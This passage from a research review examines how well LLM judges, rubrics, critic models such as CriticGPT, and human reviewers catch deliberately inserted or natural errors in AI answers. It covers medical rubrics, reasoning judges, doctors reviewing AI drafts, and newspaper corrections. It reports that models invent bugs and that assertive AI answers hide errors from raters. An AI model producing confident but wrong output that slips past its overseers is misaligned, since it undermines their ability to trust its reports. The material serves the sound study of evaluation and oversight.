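| HealthBench | 31% | 58% | 11% |
| LiveMedBench | 16% | 77% | 7% |
| HealthBench Professional | 7% | 89% | 4% |

Some of the ties may be reasonable, because not every error was serious. Twelve clinical reviewers assessed 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers per pair, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or care. But they agreed strongly that wrong doses and wrong thresholds (cut-offs or targets, such as a patient's target blood pressure) could change the diagnosis or care, and the rubrics were particularly poor at catching both.

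To find out why, the researchers had three language models decide which criteria concerned the changed part of the answer. They left out the generic criteria that HealthBench uses for many questions.

| Error in HealthBench answers | Original scored higher | No relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when the patient needs care | 73% | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 61% | 45% |
| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 57% | 47% |
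| Missing step or warning | 34% | 35% |
| Wrong dose | 20% | 72% |
| Invented study or statistic | 19% | 95% |
| Wrong threshold | 16% | 88% |

Overall, 66% of the errors had no relevant criterion. A doctor writing a rubric can foresee that an answer about chest pain should mention emergency care, but can't list every possible wrong number or invented study. This explains missing steps less well. Most of them had a relevant criterion, but the original answer scored higher in only a third of the pairs, which suggests that the judge also overlooked omissions that the rubric covered.

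Even relevant criteria worked only moderately well. They favoured the original answer over the corrupted copy about 22 percentage points more often than the reverse. This may be partly because relevance was defined loosely. For a wrong dose, a criterion was relevant if it referred to the drug. "Recommends paracetamol" would therefore qualify, even though an answer recommending an overdose of paracetamol also meets it. If many criteria were like this, even fewer errors had a criterion that could detect them.

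Adding more criteria didn't solve the problem. Questions with longer rubrics produced fewer ties, but the extra differences in score favoured the corrupted copy almost as often as the original. A better judge helped somewhat but still missed most of the errors. On a similar set of 2,039 pairs, the original scored higher 31% of the time with GPT-4.1, HealthBench's standard judge, and 40% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

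Farrow and colleagues then added criteria that described the 13 kinds of error. With these criteria, GPT-4.1 flagged invented evidence in 91% of the corrupted answers and only 1% of the matching originals, but it was mostly reacting to the presence of an added study. When the researchers replaced the invented studies with real ones published after 2024, GPT-4.1 flagged 29 of 30 as invented. It also flagged 8 of 10 real studies from before 2024. Comparison with the original answers couldn't reveal this problem because they had no added study, so the right harmless edit here is to add a real one.

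The new criteria raised the detection rate only to 31% for wrong doses and 17% for wrong thresholds. Looking up the facts worked better. The researchers took 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally, had GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims, and searched Google for evidence on each one. The system extracted the inserted error as a claim in 89% of the pairs and found 88% of those claims unsupported. It also flagged the original text in 55% of the pairs. Nobody had checked the originals for mistakes, so some of those flags may be right, but a developer who used the system to reject answers would also reject many that are probably sound.

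In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu (2026) report results that at first seem more favourable. They damaged answers in HealthBench and in WildBench, a benchmark of general questions, by reversing the meaning of sentences, deleting text or adding irrelevant material. Scores fell sharply as they reversed more sentences, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench.

The two studies are compatible because they insert very different amounts of error. If the score and the share of altered sentences both run from 0 to 1, those slopes imply that reversing one sentence in 20 would lower the score by only about 0.02 or 0.03 on average. Reversing many sentences will eventually contradict something in the rubric, but a single wrong dose may not.

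Irrelevant additions had much less effect. Sharma and colleagues often had to alter more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by a quarter. This is partly expected, since padding doesn't remove the content that earns points. An evaluator can fail to penalize an invented study for the same reason, because the study adds a false claim but removes nothing the rubric rewards.

### Reasoning and final answers corrupted separately

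A judge can often evaluate a mathematical solution without outside information, since it can check each step against the one before. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) used this in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* to test whether judges check the steps or only the result.

Their target was a metric for models that solve mathematical problems. The older metric, Pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts reaches the correct answer. With n attempts, of which c are correct, the formula is

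Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A lucky guess counts as much as a sound solution. CoT-Pass@k tries to fix this by having an LLM judge read the chain of thought, the model's written reasoning. It uses the same formula, but c includes only the attempts with a correct answer and reasoning that the judge approves.

The researchers took 720 correct solutions to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and used fixed rules to make four corrupted versions of each. Wrong numbers were always close to the right ones, for example one higher or with two digits swapped. Three models judged every version three times, and the majority verdict counted. The figures for the shortened version come from rounded differences.

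| Version of the solution | Accepted by DeepSeek V4-Flash | Accepted by Qwen3.6 | Accepted by R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed everywhere it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning had no measurable effect on any judge. The researchers didn't check by hand whether later steps depended on the number, so some of these edits may have been unimportant. A judge might also have treated the change as a minor slip. Deleting a quarter of the reasoning is a more serious flaw, but it lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 percentage points.

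The last two rows compare changing the answer throughout the solution with changing it only at the end. Changing it throughout introduces more false statements, so a judge that checked the steps should reject the solution at least as often. Qwen3.6 instead accepted it more often, 54% of the time compared with 34%. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that the verdicts of V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 depend mainly on whether the reasoning agrees with the final answer. R1-distill, the original judge for CoT-Pass@k, showed no such increase, but it accepted most of the wrong answers in both cases.

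The conclusion fits Qwen3.6 better than V4-Flash, which still rejected 75% of the solutions in which the wrong answer appeared consistently. V4-Flash must have had some other way of detecting these errors. It may have solved the problem itself and compared answers, which would also explain why it ignored a wrong number in the middle of a solution with the right answer. The judges' reasoning might show whether they did this, but the researchers analysed only the verdicts.

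A judge that only has to decide whether the final answer is right can reasonably accept flawed reasoning. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) points out that flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. This reason doesn't apply to CoT-Pass@k, where the judge's only purpose is to assess the reasoning.

The weakness affects reported scores. With 64 attempts and k set to 64, a question earns full credit if the judge approves just one correct attempt. Requiring the judge's approval lowered the average score by 19.7 percentage points for older Qwen2.5 models. For newer models, which often get a problem right in dozens of attempts, the drop was only 4.1 points. The small drop could mean that the newer models reason well, but researchers can't establish that with a judge that accepts altered steps as readily as correct ones.

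## Whether people notice inserted errors

Journal editors tested people with inserted errors long before anyone tested language models this way. In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had accepted, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on two of the weaknesses on average. None spotted more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*, a 2024 review. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference, and every group averaged between 1.7 and 2.1. These counts may understate what the reviewers noticed. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from what appears to be the same experiment recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more if the editors wanted a fuller review.

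### Bugs inserted into ChatGPT's code

OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested how well the people whose ratings were used to train ChatGPT could find bugs. It compared them with ChatGPT and with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to point out problems in code.

Contractors took answers consisting mostly of Python code from ChatGPT's training data and inserted subtle bugs. They also described each bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function that makes a list of n separate empty lists. The contractor changed it to repeat a single empty list n times. The output looks the same at first, but adding an item to one of the lists now adds it to all of them.

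To keep the bugs subtle, the contractors ran an LLM critic on the altered code three times and checked that it missed the bug at least once. OpenAI did not enforce this check strictly. If the critic had an independent 80% chance of catching a bug on each attempt, the bug would still pass the check 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). The check therefore removed the most obvious bugs but let through many that the critic would usually catch.

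OpenAI also trained models to distinguish altered from unaltered code. Small models struggled, which suggests that the edits left no obvious traces.

Other contractors from the same pool then reviewed the altered code. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each item. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, but they declined only 4% of them.

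To decide whether a review had caught the bug, OpenAI showed contractors the bug's description and four reviews of the same code. The contractors didn't know who or what had written each review, and none of them judged a review they had written. They rated from 1 to 7 whether each review mentioned the bug. They agreed with each other more on this question than on whether a review was thorough or contained false claims.

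ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught far more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. The paper plots these rates in a bar chart without stating the figures. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

People and models reviewed the same code, so their results can be compared directly, but two features of the test could have affected the size of the gap. The filter removed bugs that a model caught every time but not bugs that people found easy, which put the models at a disadvantage. CriticGPT had an advantage because it had trained on thousands of reviews of code with similar inserted bugs. That training can't explain why ChatGPT also beat the contractors, since ChatGPT had none.

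McAleese and colleagues don't claim that the models outperformed the best programmers. They think some people would surely do better, but describe these contractors as representative of the experienced ones who rated ChatGPT's answers. Such contractors are more relevant than the best programmers to a company that trains models on their ratings.

### Why the contractors missed so many bugs

After reading the human reviews, the researchers offered three explanations, which they ranked by importance:

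1. the contractors made fewer comments than the models;
2. they sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library;
3. some of the bugs were very hard to find.

If the ranking is right, much of the gap came from how much people wrote rather than how well they could read code. A review with ten comments is more likely to mention any particular bug than a review with two. A contractor may also have found one serious problem and stopped, as the journal reviewer did, or noticed the inserted bug and thought it too minor to report.

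The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because it counts only what people wrote down. An experimenter could ask the contractors afterwards whether the altered lines were correct. Those who then identified the bug knew enough to catch it, though they might not have noticed it without the prompt. Asking every reviewer, human or model, for the same number of comments would also make the comparison fairer.

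### Invented bugs

The models' reviews were longer than the human reviews and contained many more trivial complaints and invented bugs. CriticGPT produced fewer of these than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still describe the rate as "quite high". They also found that models that invented more bugs tended to catch more real ones.

CriticGPT's developers could adjust this balance. For each piece of code, they generated 28 candidate reviews and chose the one with the highest value of

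reward model score + c × number of passages criticised

where c is a number they set in advance. The reward model estimates how highly a contractor would rate the review. Raising c favours longer reviews, which catch more bugs but also make more false claims. In the main results, CriticGPT criticised an average of four passages per review.

The detection rate therefore depends partly on the choice of c. The researchers say they don't know which value of c would produce the best training data. To find out, they would have to collect a separate set of ratings at each value and train a model on each set, which they considered too expensive.

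Every item in the two main test sets contained a known bug, so the study couldn't measure paired discrimination. Human reviewers might do better relative to the models on that measure, since they reported fewer nonexistent bugs.

### People working with CriticGPT

In another version of the test, contractors started from a review that CriticGPT had already written. They could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited them or added new ones.

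| Reviewer | Thoroughness | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | Between the two |
| CriticGPT alone | Much higher than a contractor alone | Most |

The contractors removed some of CriticGPT's false claims but did not make its reviews noticeably more thorough. This fits how they used the tool, since they rarely added comments and so would rarely have caught a bug that the model missed.

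Checking a specific claim is also easier than searching a whole program for an unknown bug. In the list example, a contractor who reads that all the lists are the same list can test this in a few seconds.

Removing false claims did not clearly make the reviews more popular. On a separate set of bugs that people had caught earlier, contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to unaided human reviews 63% of the time, and the combined reviews to unaided ones 60% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so there may be no real difference between the two rates.

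CriticGPT also helped people find problems in answers that other reviewers had approved. The researchers ran a version of it on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

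Some of the difference may come from selection, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. A confident critique might also persuade people to mark down an answer that is fine. Researchers could measure how often this happens by showing some contractors a deliberately false critique.

Critiques from an early model made no significant difference to how well contractors judged solutions to difficult programming problems. McAleese and colleagues gave the contractors 20 minutes to choose the correct one of two model-written solutions without running the code. One solution had passed all its tests and the other had failed. The contractors did worse as the problems got harder. The researchers suspect the critic was too weak for the task. They had generated many solutions to find a correct one for each problem but used only one critique per solution.

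### Inserted bugs and bugs that people had already caught

The set of previously caught bugs came from ordinary ChatGPT answers. A rater had given each answer a low score and clearly described what was wrong. McAleese and colleagues compared these bugs with the inserted ones:

| | Inserted bugs | Previously caught bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Who introduced the bug | A contractor | ChatGPT |
| How it entered the test | An LLM critic usually had to miss it at least once | A person had noticed it |
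| Human reviews rated thorough | Less often | More often |
| Average severity | Higher | Lower |
| CriticGPT's review preferred to the human one | More than 80% of the time | 63% of the time |

The natural bugs in the test were ones that somebody had already found, so any ChatGPT bugs that every rater overlooked would be missing from the set. The comparison therefore can't show that inserted bugs are generally harder to find than natural ones. It does show that the size of CriticGPT's advantage over people depends heavily on how researchers choose the bugs.

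Training on inserted bugs had mixed effects. CriticGPT learned to leave some types of error out of its reviews because they were rare among the inserted bugs. Without the search for longer reviews, it could be less thorough than ChatGPT on previously caught bugs. But critics that OpenAI trained only on reviews of unaltered code did much worse on both inserted and previously caught bugs, according to automatic evaluations. The researchers think this is because contractors disagreed more about which review was better when they had no known bug to look for.

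### Doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages

CriticGPT's human reviewers knew their job was to criticise the code, whereas doctors who use AI to draft replies to patients mainly want to send a suitable answer. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors would correct mistakes in such drafts.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the design. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-generated replies. They could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the replies contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

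- a misspelled drug name;
- out-of-date advice about COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty reply unchanged.

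These figures imply that some doctors edited a reply and still left the error in. If at least 65% missed an error and at most 45% sent the reply unedited, then at least 20%, or four doctors, changed something else. A hospital that counted edits as a sign of careful review would wrongly conclude that those doctors had reviewed the reply carefully.

Doctors missed the four faulty replies 66.6% of the time on average, and each one at least 65% of the time, so the rates for all four must have been similar. They missed the child's medical emergency about as often as the misspelled drug name, even though the emergency is far more dangerous. Only five doctors identified the emergency.

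With only 20 doctors, the estimates are imprecise. For an error that 13 of them missed, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 43% to 82%. The doctors all came from one hospital system, and four errors are too few to show which kinds doctors tend to miss. Still, these results give little support to the claim that a doctor's approval makes an AI draft safe.

The simulation may have made the doctors more or less careful than usual. They might have been less careful because no real patient could come to harm. But more than a fifth of the replies contained errors, and if errors are rarer in practice, doctors may come to expect correct drafts and check them less closely. Biro and colleagues suggest that this had already begun to happen during the experiment, because most of the drafts were correct.

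After the task, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suggest other reasons for the missed errors, including tiredness, heavy workloads, and a tendency to stop looking for other diagnoses once one seems plausible. The results don't show which of these mattered most. An experimenter could test the effect of trust by showing two groups of doctors the same faulty reply, telling one group that an AI wrote it and the other that a colleague did.

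A comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies without a draft would also help. If many of them also overlooked the child's symptoms, reliance on AI would not be the main problem. The summaries don't report a test of language models on the same messages, so the experiment can't show whether an LLM judge would have caught more of the errors.

### Confident wording

People may also trust an answer because of how it sounds. In 2023, Hosking and colleagues prompted models to answer in a cautious or an assertive tone. Crowdworkers checked the answers for factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. The errors were the models' own, not inserted, so nobody knew in advance where they were.

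The last column below divides the crowdworkers' rate by the researchers' rate. It gives the largest share of wrong answers that the crowdworkers could have caught, assuming the researchers were right and their sample was typical.

| Tone | Crowdworkers found an error | Researchers found an error | Largest share crowdworkers could have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
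| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The true shares were probably lower, because the crowdworkers may have flagged some correct answers. The researchers' figures are rough, though. They match 6 wrong answers out of 48, 12 out of 59 and 14 out of 57, so changing one or two decisions would noticeably change them. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they describe their ratings as not strictly unbiased.

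Lack of time probably contributed to the misses. Crowdworkers earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes reading two answers and checking them for seven kinds of error. The instructions also told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and a few searches could easily take longer than that.

Besides differing in tone, the cautious answers tended to be shorter and to contain fewer factual claims, which may have made their errors easier to find. An experimenter could better isolate the effect of tone by inserting the same wrong date into two answers that make the same claims, one written cautiously and the other assertively, and giving each to a different group of people.

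Answers rated as more assertive also tended to get higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. An assertive tone may have raised the quality ratings, or better answers may sound more confident. If tone did raise the ratings, training on people's preferences could make a model sound more certain without making it more accurate, and the same people would then find its mistakes harder to notice.

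In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, Chen and colleagues (2024) added factual errors, invented references or more attractive formatting to answers, then checked how these changes affected the choices of people and language models. Both groups were vulnerable to the changes, to varying degrees.

### What users' complaints add

Users sometimes tell a chatbot when its answer is wrong. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend tested whether such complaints help a model fix errors it would otherwise miss, using both inserted errors and real conversations.

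For the inserted errors, Gemini 3 Flash altered answers that OpenAI's o3 had written to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic. It made four corrupted copies of each answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared originals with their copies:

| Type of error | Example | Judge chose the original |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed cause and effect | Higher interest rates cause inflation, instead of inflation causing higher rates | 96.6% |
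| Crucial omission | A command that should delete inactive accounts deletes every account | 98.7% |
| Swapped name | The answer recommends the wrong programming library | 99.4% |
| Reversed logic | An installation goes ahead only if the user is not an administrator | 99.2% |

Two human annotators checked a sample of the altered copies and confirmed that 59 of 64 (92.2%) were wrong. In a separate sample of creative writing, only 19 of 32 (59.4%) were wrong, so the researchers left creative writing out of their main results.

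Like the reviewers who validated the Korean errors, these annotators knew what had changed, so the 92% doesn't show how often people notice errors.

The researchers then had two models improve the corrupted answers, with and without feedback. A language model wrote the feedback in the style of a casual user, for example by pointing out that the cause and effect were the wrong way round. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the errors without feedback and 96% with it. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the share rose from 49% to 81%. Even a blunt reply that the answer was wrong, with no details, raised the share by about 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen.

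In 205 cases, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error only when it had feedback. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the corrected answer with the one that still contained the error, it chose the corrected answer only 55% of the time, although it had preferred the originals to their corrupted copies in at least 96.6% of comparisons.

Part of the drop probably comes from the choice of cases, which were errors that another Gemini model had failed to fix on its own. The comparison was also harder, because two separate rewrites can differ in content, length and layout. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that rewrites without feedback contained more changes to style and fewer to substance, and they think the judge favoured the more polished text. A judge can therefore score almost perfectly when comparing nearly identical answers and still overlook the same kind of error when the answers differ in other ways.

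People might also find these comparisons difficult. In a small trial, people could not judge the rewrites reliably because the answers were too long and the topics too varied, so there is no human score to compare with the judge's 55%.

The real complaints came from a public collection of conversations with chatbots. A language model found replies in which users objected to an answer, and another removed complaints about personal taste, such as a user asking for a vegan recipe only after receiving one with meat. This left complaints that should matter to anyone who asked the same question. The researchers used 1,000 examples.

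| Model rewriting the answer | Resolved the complaint without seeing it | Resolved it after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Users' reactions seemed to reveal problems that the models had missed, although Gemini resolved most of them unaided. A user may know things that aren't in the conversation, such as the error message that appeared when they ran the code. A complaint based on that knowledge gives the model new evidence, and the user's advantage then has little to do with reading more carefully.

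When only the rewrite with feedback resolved the complaint, the judge preferred that rewrite in 34% of Gemini's cases and 54% of Qwen's. But these figures depend on a language model's labels for which complaints each rewrite resolved. Human annotators agreed with those labels only slightly more than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may therefore have been reasonable choices.

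The complaints also can't show how often users notice errors. The researchers selected conversations in which someone had objected, so users who accepted a wrong answer are missing from the data. Measuring how often users notice errors would require showing them answers with known errors and counting how many object.

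## Natural errors as a check on inserted ones

Developers mostly want evaluators to catch natural errors, the mistakes a model or writer makes without anyone inserting them. A detection rate for inserted errors helps developers only if it predicts how well the evaluator catches natural ones. Software testers have long made the same assumption when they use inserted bugs to estimate how many bugs remain in a program.

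### The fault-seeding estimate

In fault seeding, someone adds known faults to a program without telling the testers. The share of these faults that the testers find estimates the share of real faults they find. Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, notes that this estimate requires the seeded faults to be representative of real ones.

Suppose a researcher inserts S errors into a collection of answers. A judge finds s of them, along with n natural errors. If the judge is equally good at finding both kinds, then n/N = s/S, where N is the total number of natural errors. Rearranging gives

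N = n × S/s

If the judge finds 40 of 100 inserted errors and 12 natural ones, the estimate is 12 × 100/40 = 30 natural errors, of which 18 are still undiscovered.

The estimate stays at 30 whatever the judge's real success rate on natural errors:

| Share of natural errors the judge really catches | True number of natural errors | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 30 |
| 40% | 30 | 30 |
| 60% | 20 | 30 |

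The estimate of natural errors is too low when inserted errors are easier to spot than natural ones, as in the first row, and too high when they are harder to spot.

The estimate is also rough even if the assumption holds. The 95% interval for 40 out of 100 runs from 31% to 50%, which alone puts N between 24 and 39. Someone has to confirm that the natural errors are real, because if four of the 12 flagged statements were true, the estimate would drop to 20.

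A single detection rate for all kinds of error can hide the fact that a checker misses one kind entirely. Among 587 unaltered agent runs that the benchmark's grader had accepted, Ghafouri's checker flagged nine, all for a skipped lab check. It had caught every inserted error of that kind, so nine is a reasonable estimate of how many of the runs skipped the check. But it had missed every inserted wrong code, so s is zero for wrong codes and the formula can't estimate how many there were.

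### Collections of errors that somebody noticed

Testing evaluators on natural errors avoids this assumption but introduces a bias. Somebody has to notice a natural error before it can enter a collection, so the collection leaves out errors that everyone overlooked. OpenAI's set of previously caught ChatGPT bugs has this problem.

Suppose there are 100 natural errors, half of them obvious and half subtle. If people notice 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, they will collect 40 obvious errors and five subtle ones. A judge that catches 60% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones will catch about 54% of the errors people collected but only 35% of all 100.

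The bias can be smaller, or even reversed, if the judge is good at noticing things that people miss. The bias also depends on how the errors got into the collection. Newspaper corrections, for example, include only mistakes that editors missed and somebody later noticed, so they leave out the most obvious mistakes as well as the ones nobody noticed.

### Detectors trained on inserted errors

The best-known evidence against relying on inserted errors comes from research on news summaries. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) trained small language models to detect false summaries and tested them on summaries that other models wrote.

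They created two kinds of training errors. For the first, a program swapped names, numbers and pronouns, negated sentences or added noise. For the second, a paraphrasing model rewrote correct summaries, and the researchers took its tenth-best attempt, which was more likely to contain a mistake than its best one. The detectors scored over 90% on new examples of the errors they had trained on. The table gives their accuracy on real summaries, where guessing would score 50%:

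| Training data | CNN/Daily Mail summaries | One-sentence BBC summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made by rules | 72–77% | 51–54% |
| Errors from paraphrasing | 64–72% | 52–54% |
| 2,000 BBC summaries labelled by people | 56% at best | 66–79% |

The inserted errors differed from the real ones. One real summary described two boys as in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. The summariser had combined two facts, an error that swapping a name wouldn't reproduce. On the BBC articles, 60% of a leading summariser's errors added information that wasn't in the article, while most errors in the CNN/Daily Mail summaries distorted information from the article.

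The last row shows that natural errors can transfer poorly too. Detectors trained on real BBC errors did little better than guessing on CNN/Daily Mail summaries. Transfer depends on how closely the training errors resemble those in the test, and natural errors from a different source may not resemble them either.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found that even a close resemblance between inserted and natural errors may not be enough. They trained small models to solve four-digit multiplications and simple Sudoku puzzles step by step. In a fifth of the training solutions, they inserted one to four wrong steps, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They then gave the models partial solutions that ended in an error and checked whether the models recognised it. The natural errors came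 from a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Recognised inserted errors | Recognised natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

For multiplication, the researchers checked how often natural errors also appeared among the inserted ones. They took 100 natural errors from each model and generated 10,000 inserted errors at the same point in each solution. At least 95% of the natural errors exactly matched an inserted one. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognise inserted errors but not the mistakes they were prone to make in a particular context. They report no such check for Sudoku, so differences between the inserted and natural errors could explain some of the drop there.

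Both studies tested models trained on inserted errors. An LLM judge that has only been prompted hasn't had the chance to learn an experimenter's editing habits, so its performance may drop less on natural errors. The results give more direct reason to worry about evaluators trained on corrupted answers, such as CriticGPT, which could be less thorough than ChatGPT on bugs that people had already caught.

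### Errors from newspaper corrections

Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, tested a prompted model on both natural and inserted errors. They used 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published between 2020 and 2023, and sorted the mistakes into 11 categories. Of the 234 mistakes, 121 were wrong words, 79 were wrong numbers, 30 affected a whole phrase and four were grammatical.

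Some error categories are typical of human writers. Japanese writers type a word by its sound and then choose the characters, so they can easily pick the wrong characters for a person's name. They also confuse units, such as barrels and gallons, or write "two tons" for 20,000 tons. The researchers looked for these three categories in 620 false answers from two collections of language model errors and found only one case.

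They then wrote programs to imitate seven of the categories in other Nikkei articles, which gave them 1,100 altered texts and 100 unaltered ones. Models had to mark the wrong words. GPT-5.4 did best, with an F1 of 52.0%. Of the words it marked, 78.7% were wrong (precision), and it found 38.8% of the wrong words (recall).

The researchers took the natural errors from 147 of the original corrections. They left out mistakes in figures and tables, and any that couldn't be fixed by replacing a word.

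| GPT-5.4 had to identify | F1 on inserted errors | F1 on real corrections |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong words | 52.0% | 16.9% |
| The sentences containing an error | 43.8% | 10.6% |

Iwamoto and colleagues suggest that the real errors require more background knowledge and follow more complex patterns. They describe the synthetic set as a controlled first step, not a substitute for real cases.

Some of the inserted errors were also easy to spot. In one, the number of a company's stores "decreased" from 306 to 693, which a reader can reject without knowing the company. GPT-5.4 did best on errors like this, which can be detected from the surrounding text. By contrast, one of the real corrections changed "sales" to "operating profit". The researchers left such near-synonyms out of the synthetic set because swapping them often didn't make the text false. The set therefore lacks a subtle kind of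 error that accounted for 18 of the 234 corrections.

The way Nikkei's errors were found probably also widened the gap. Editors had already removed the mistakes they could see, and some of the rest may have been obvious only to the company or person in the article. Editors usually haven't screened a model's own errors, so GPT-5.4 might do better on those than on the errors Nikkei corrected.

The researchers ran only GPT-5.4 on the real corrections, so the study can't show whether evaluators would rank the same on those as on the synthetic errors. Training two smaller models on the synthetic errors raised their F1 on new synthetic errors, in one case from 10.9% to 36.2%. Given the results from summaries and multiplication, it would be especially useful to know whether this improvement carries over to real corrections.

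### Cultural errors in long answers

*JuICE*, the collection of cultural and linguistic errors in answers about four countries, contains only natural errors. Native speakers confirmed 7,470 errors that people or language models had found.

Some of these errors are unlikely to appear on an experimenter's checklist. One story uses the scent of jasmine to make an Indonesian city seem pleasant, although many Indonesian readers associate jasmine with funerals. No individual statement is false, so there is no fact for an editor to change. Judges did poorly on errors that take this kind of interpretation to notice. The six best judges found only 19% to 31% of the places where an answer lacked essential cultural context.

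The researchers acknowledge that the collection is conservative and may miss some subtle errors. The annotators came largely from universities, so the collection may favour errors that young, educated people notice. Obvious mistakes may also have distracted them from subtler ones. Bengali answers contained many obvious language errors, and the annotators reported proportionally fewer subtle cultural errors in them than in American English answers.

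The ranking of judges changes with who found the errors. On all the confirmed errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest F1, at 0.51, and Gemma 4 31B came fifth, at 0.43. On only the errors that people had found, Gemma came first, at 0.26, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.25. These three scores are too close for their order to mean much, but Gemini 3.1 Pro no longer has a clear lead, perhaps because that lead depended on errors that an earlier Gemini model had found.

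*JuICE* has no inserted errors for comparison, and few of its judges appear in studies of inserted errors. It shares only Claude Haiku 4.5 with *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, the test with polished and padded answers, so their rankings of judges can't be compared.

The study offers a hint about whether examples of one kind of error help a model find other kinds. When the researchers added examples of only plain language mistakes and false cultural facts to Gemma's prompt, Gemma found fewer errors in four of the five subtler categories. Adding definitions and examples for every category raised its overall recall from 0.34 to 0.39 but lowered its precision from 0.60 to 0.52.

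### Long solutions with annotated flaws

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled datasets with both inserted and natural flaws. The researchers wanted to know whether an evaluator that rejects a solution can also identify what is wrong with it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) added stronger models in an updated version of the paper, which supplies the results below:

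| Dataset | Where the flaws came from | Best model identified the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA, mostly mathematics and science | GPT-4 inserted them and the researchers revised them | 87% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus, advanced science | GPT-4 drafted flawed solutions and experts revised most of them | 69% |
| Adversarial MedQA, medicine | GPT-4 made them while answering | 80% |
| CELS, on surgery, law and the invented language Lojban | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made them while arguing for assigned answers | 82–87% |

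The natural flaws were not consistently harder or easier to identify than the inserted ones. But the datasets cover different subjects, so the table can't isolate the effect of a flaw's origin. The natural flaws in CELS are also slightly artificial, because the researchers asked the models to defend opposite answers to the same question, which meant half the arguments had to reach a wrong conclusion.

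The researchers used GPT-4's failures to select both natural and inserted errors. For Adversarial MedQA, they picked questions so that GPT-4 would get 80% of them wrong. For Python650, a fifth dataset, GPT-4 inserted bugs into working programs, and the researchers kept 325 bugs that GPT-4 then failed to notice. OpenAI's o3, a later model, separated the correct programs from the faulty ones almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.98, so a dataset that is hard for one model can be easy for later ones.

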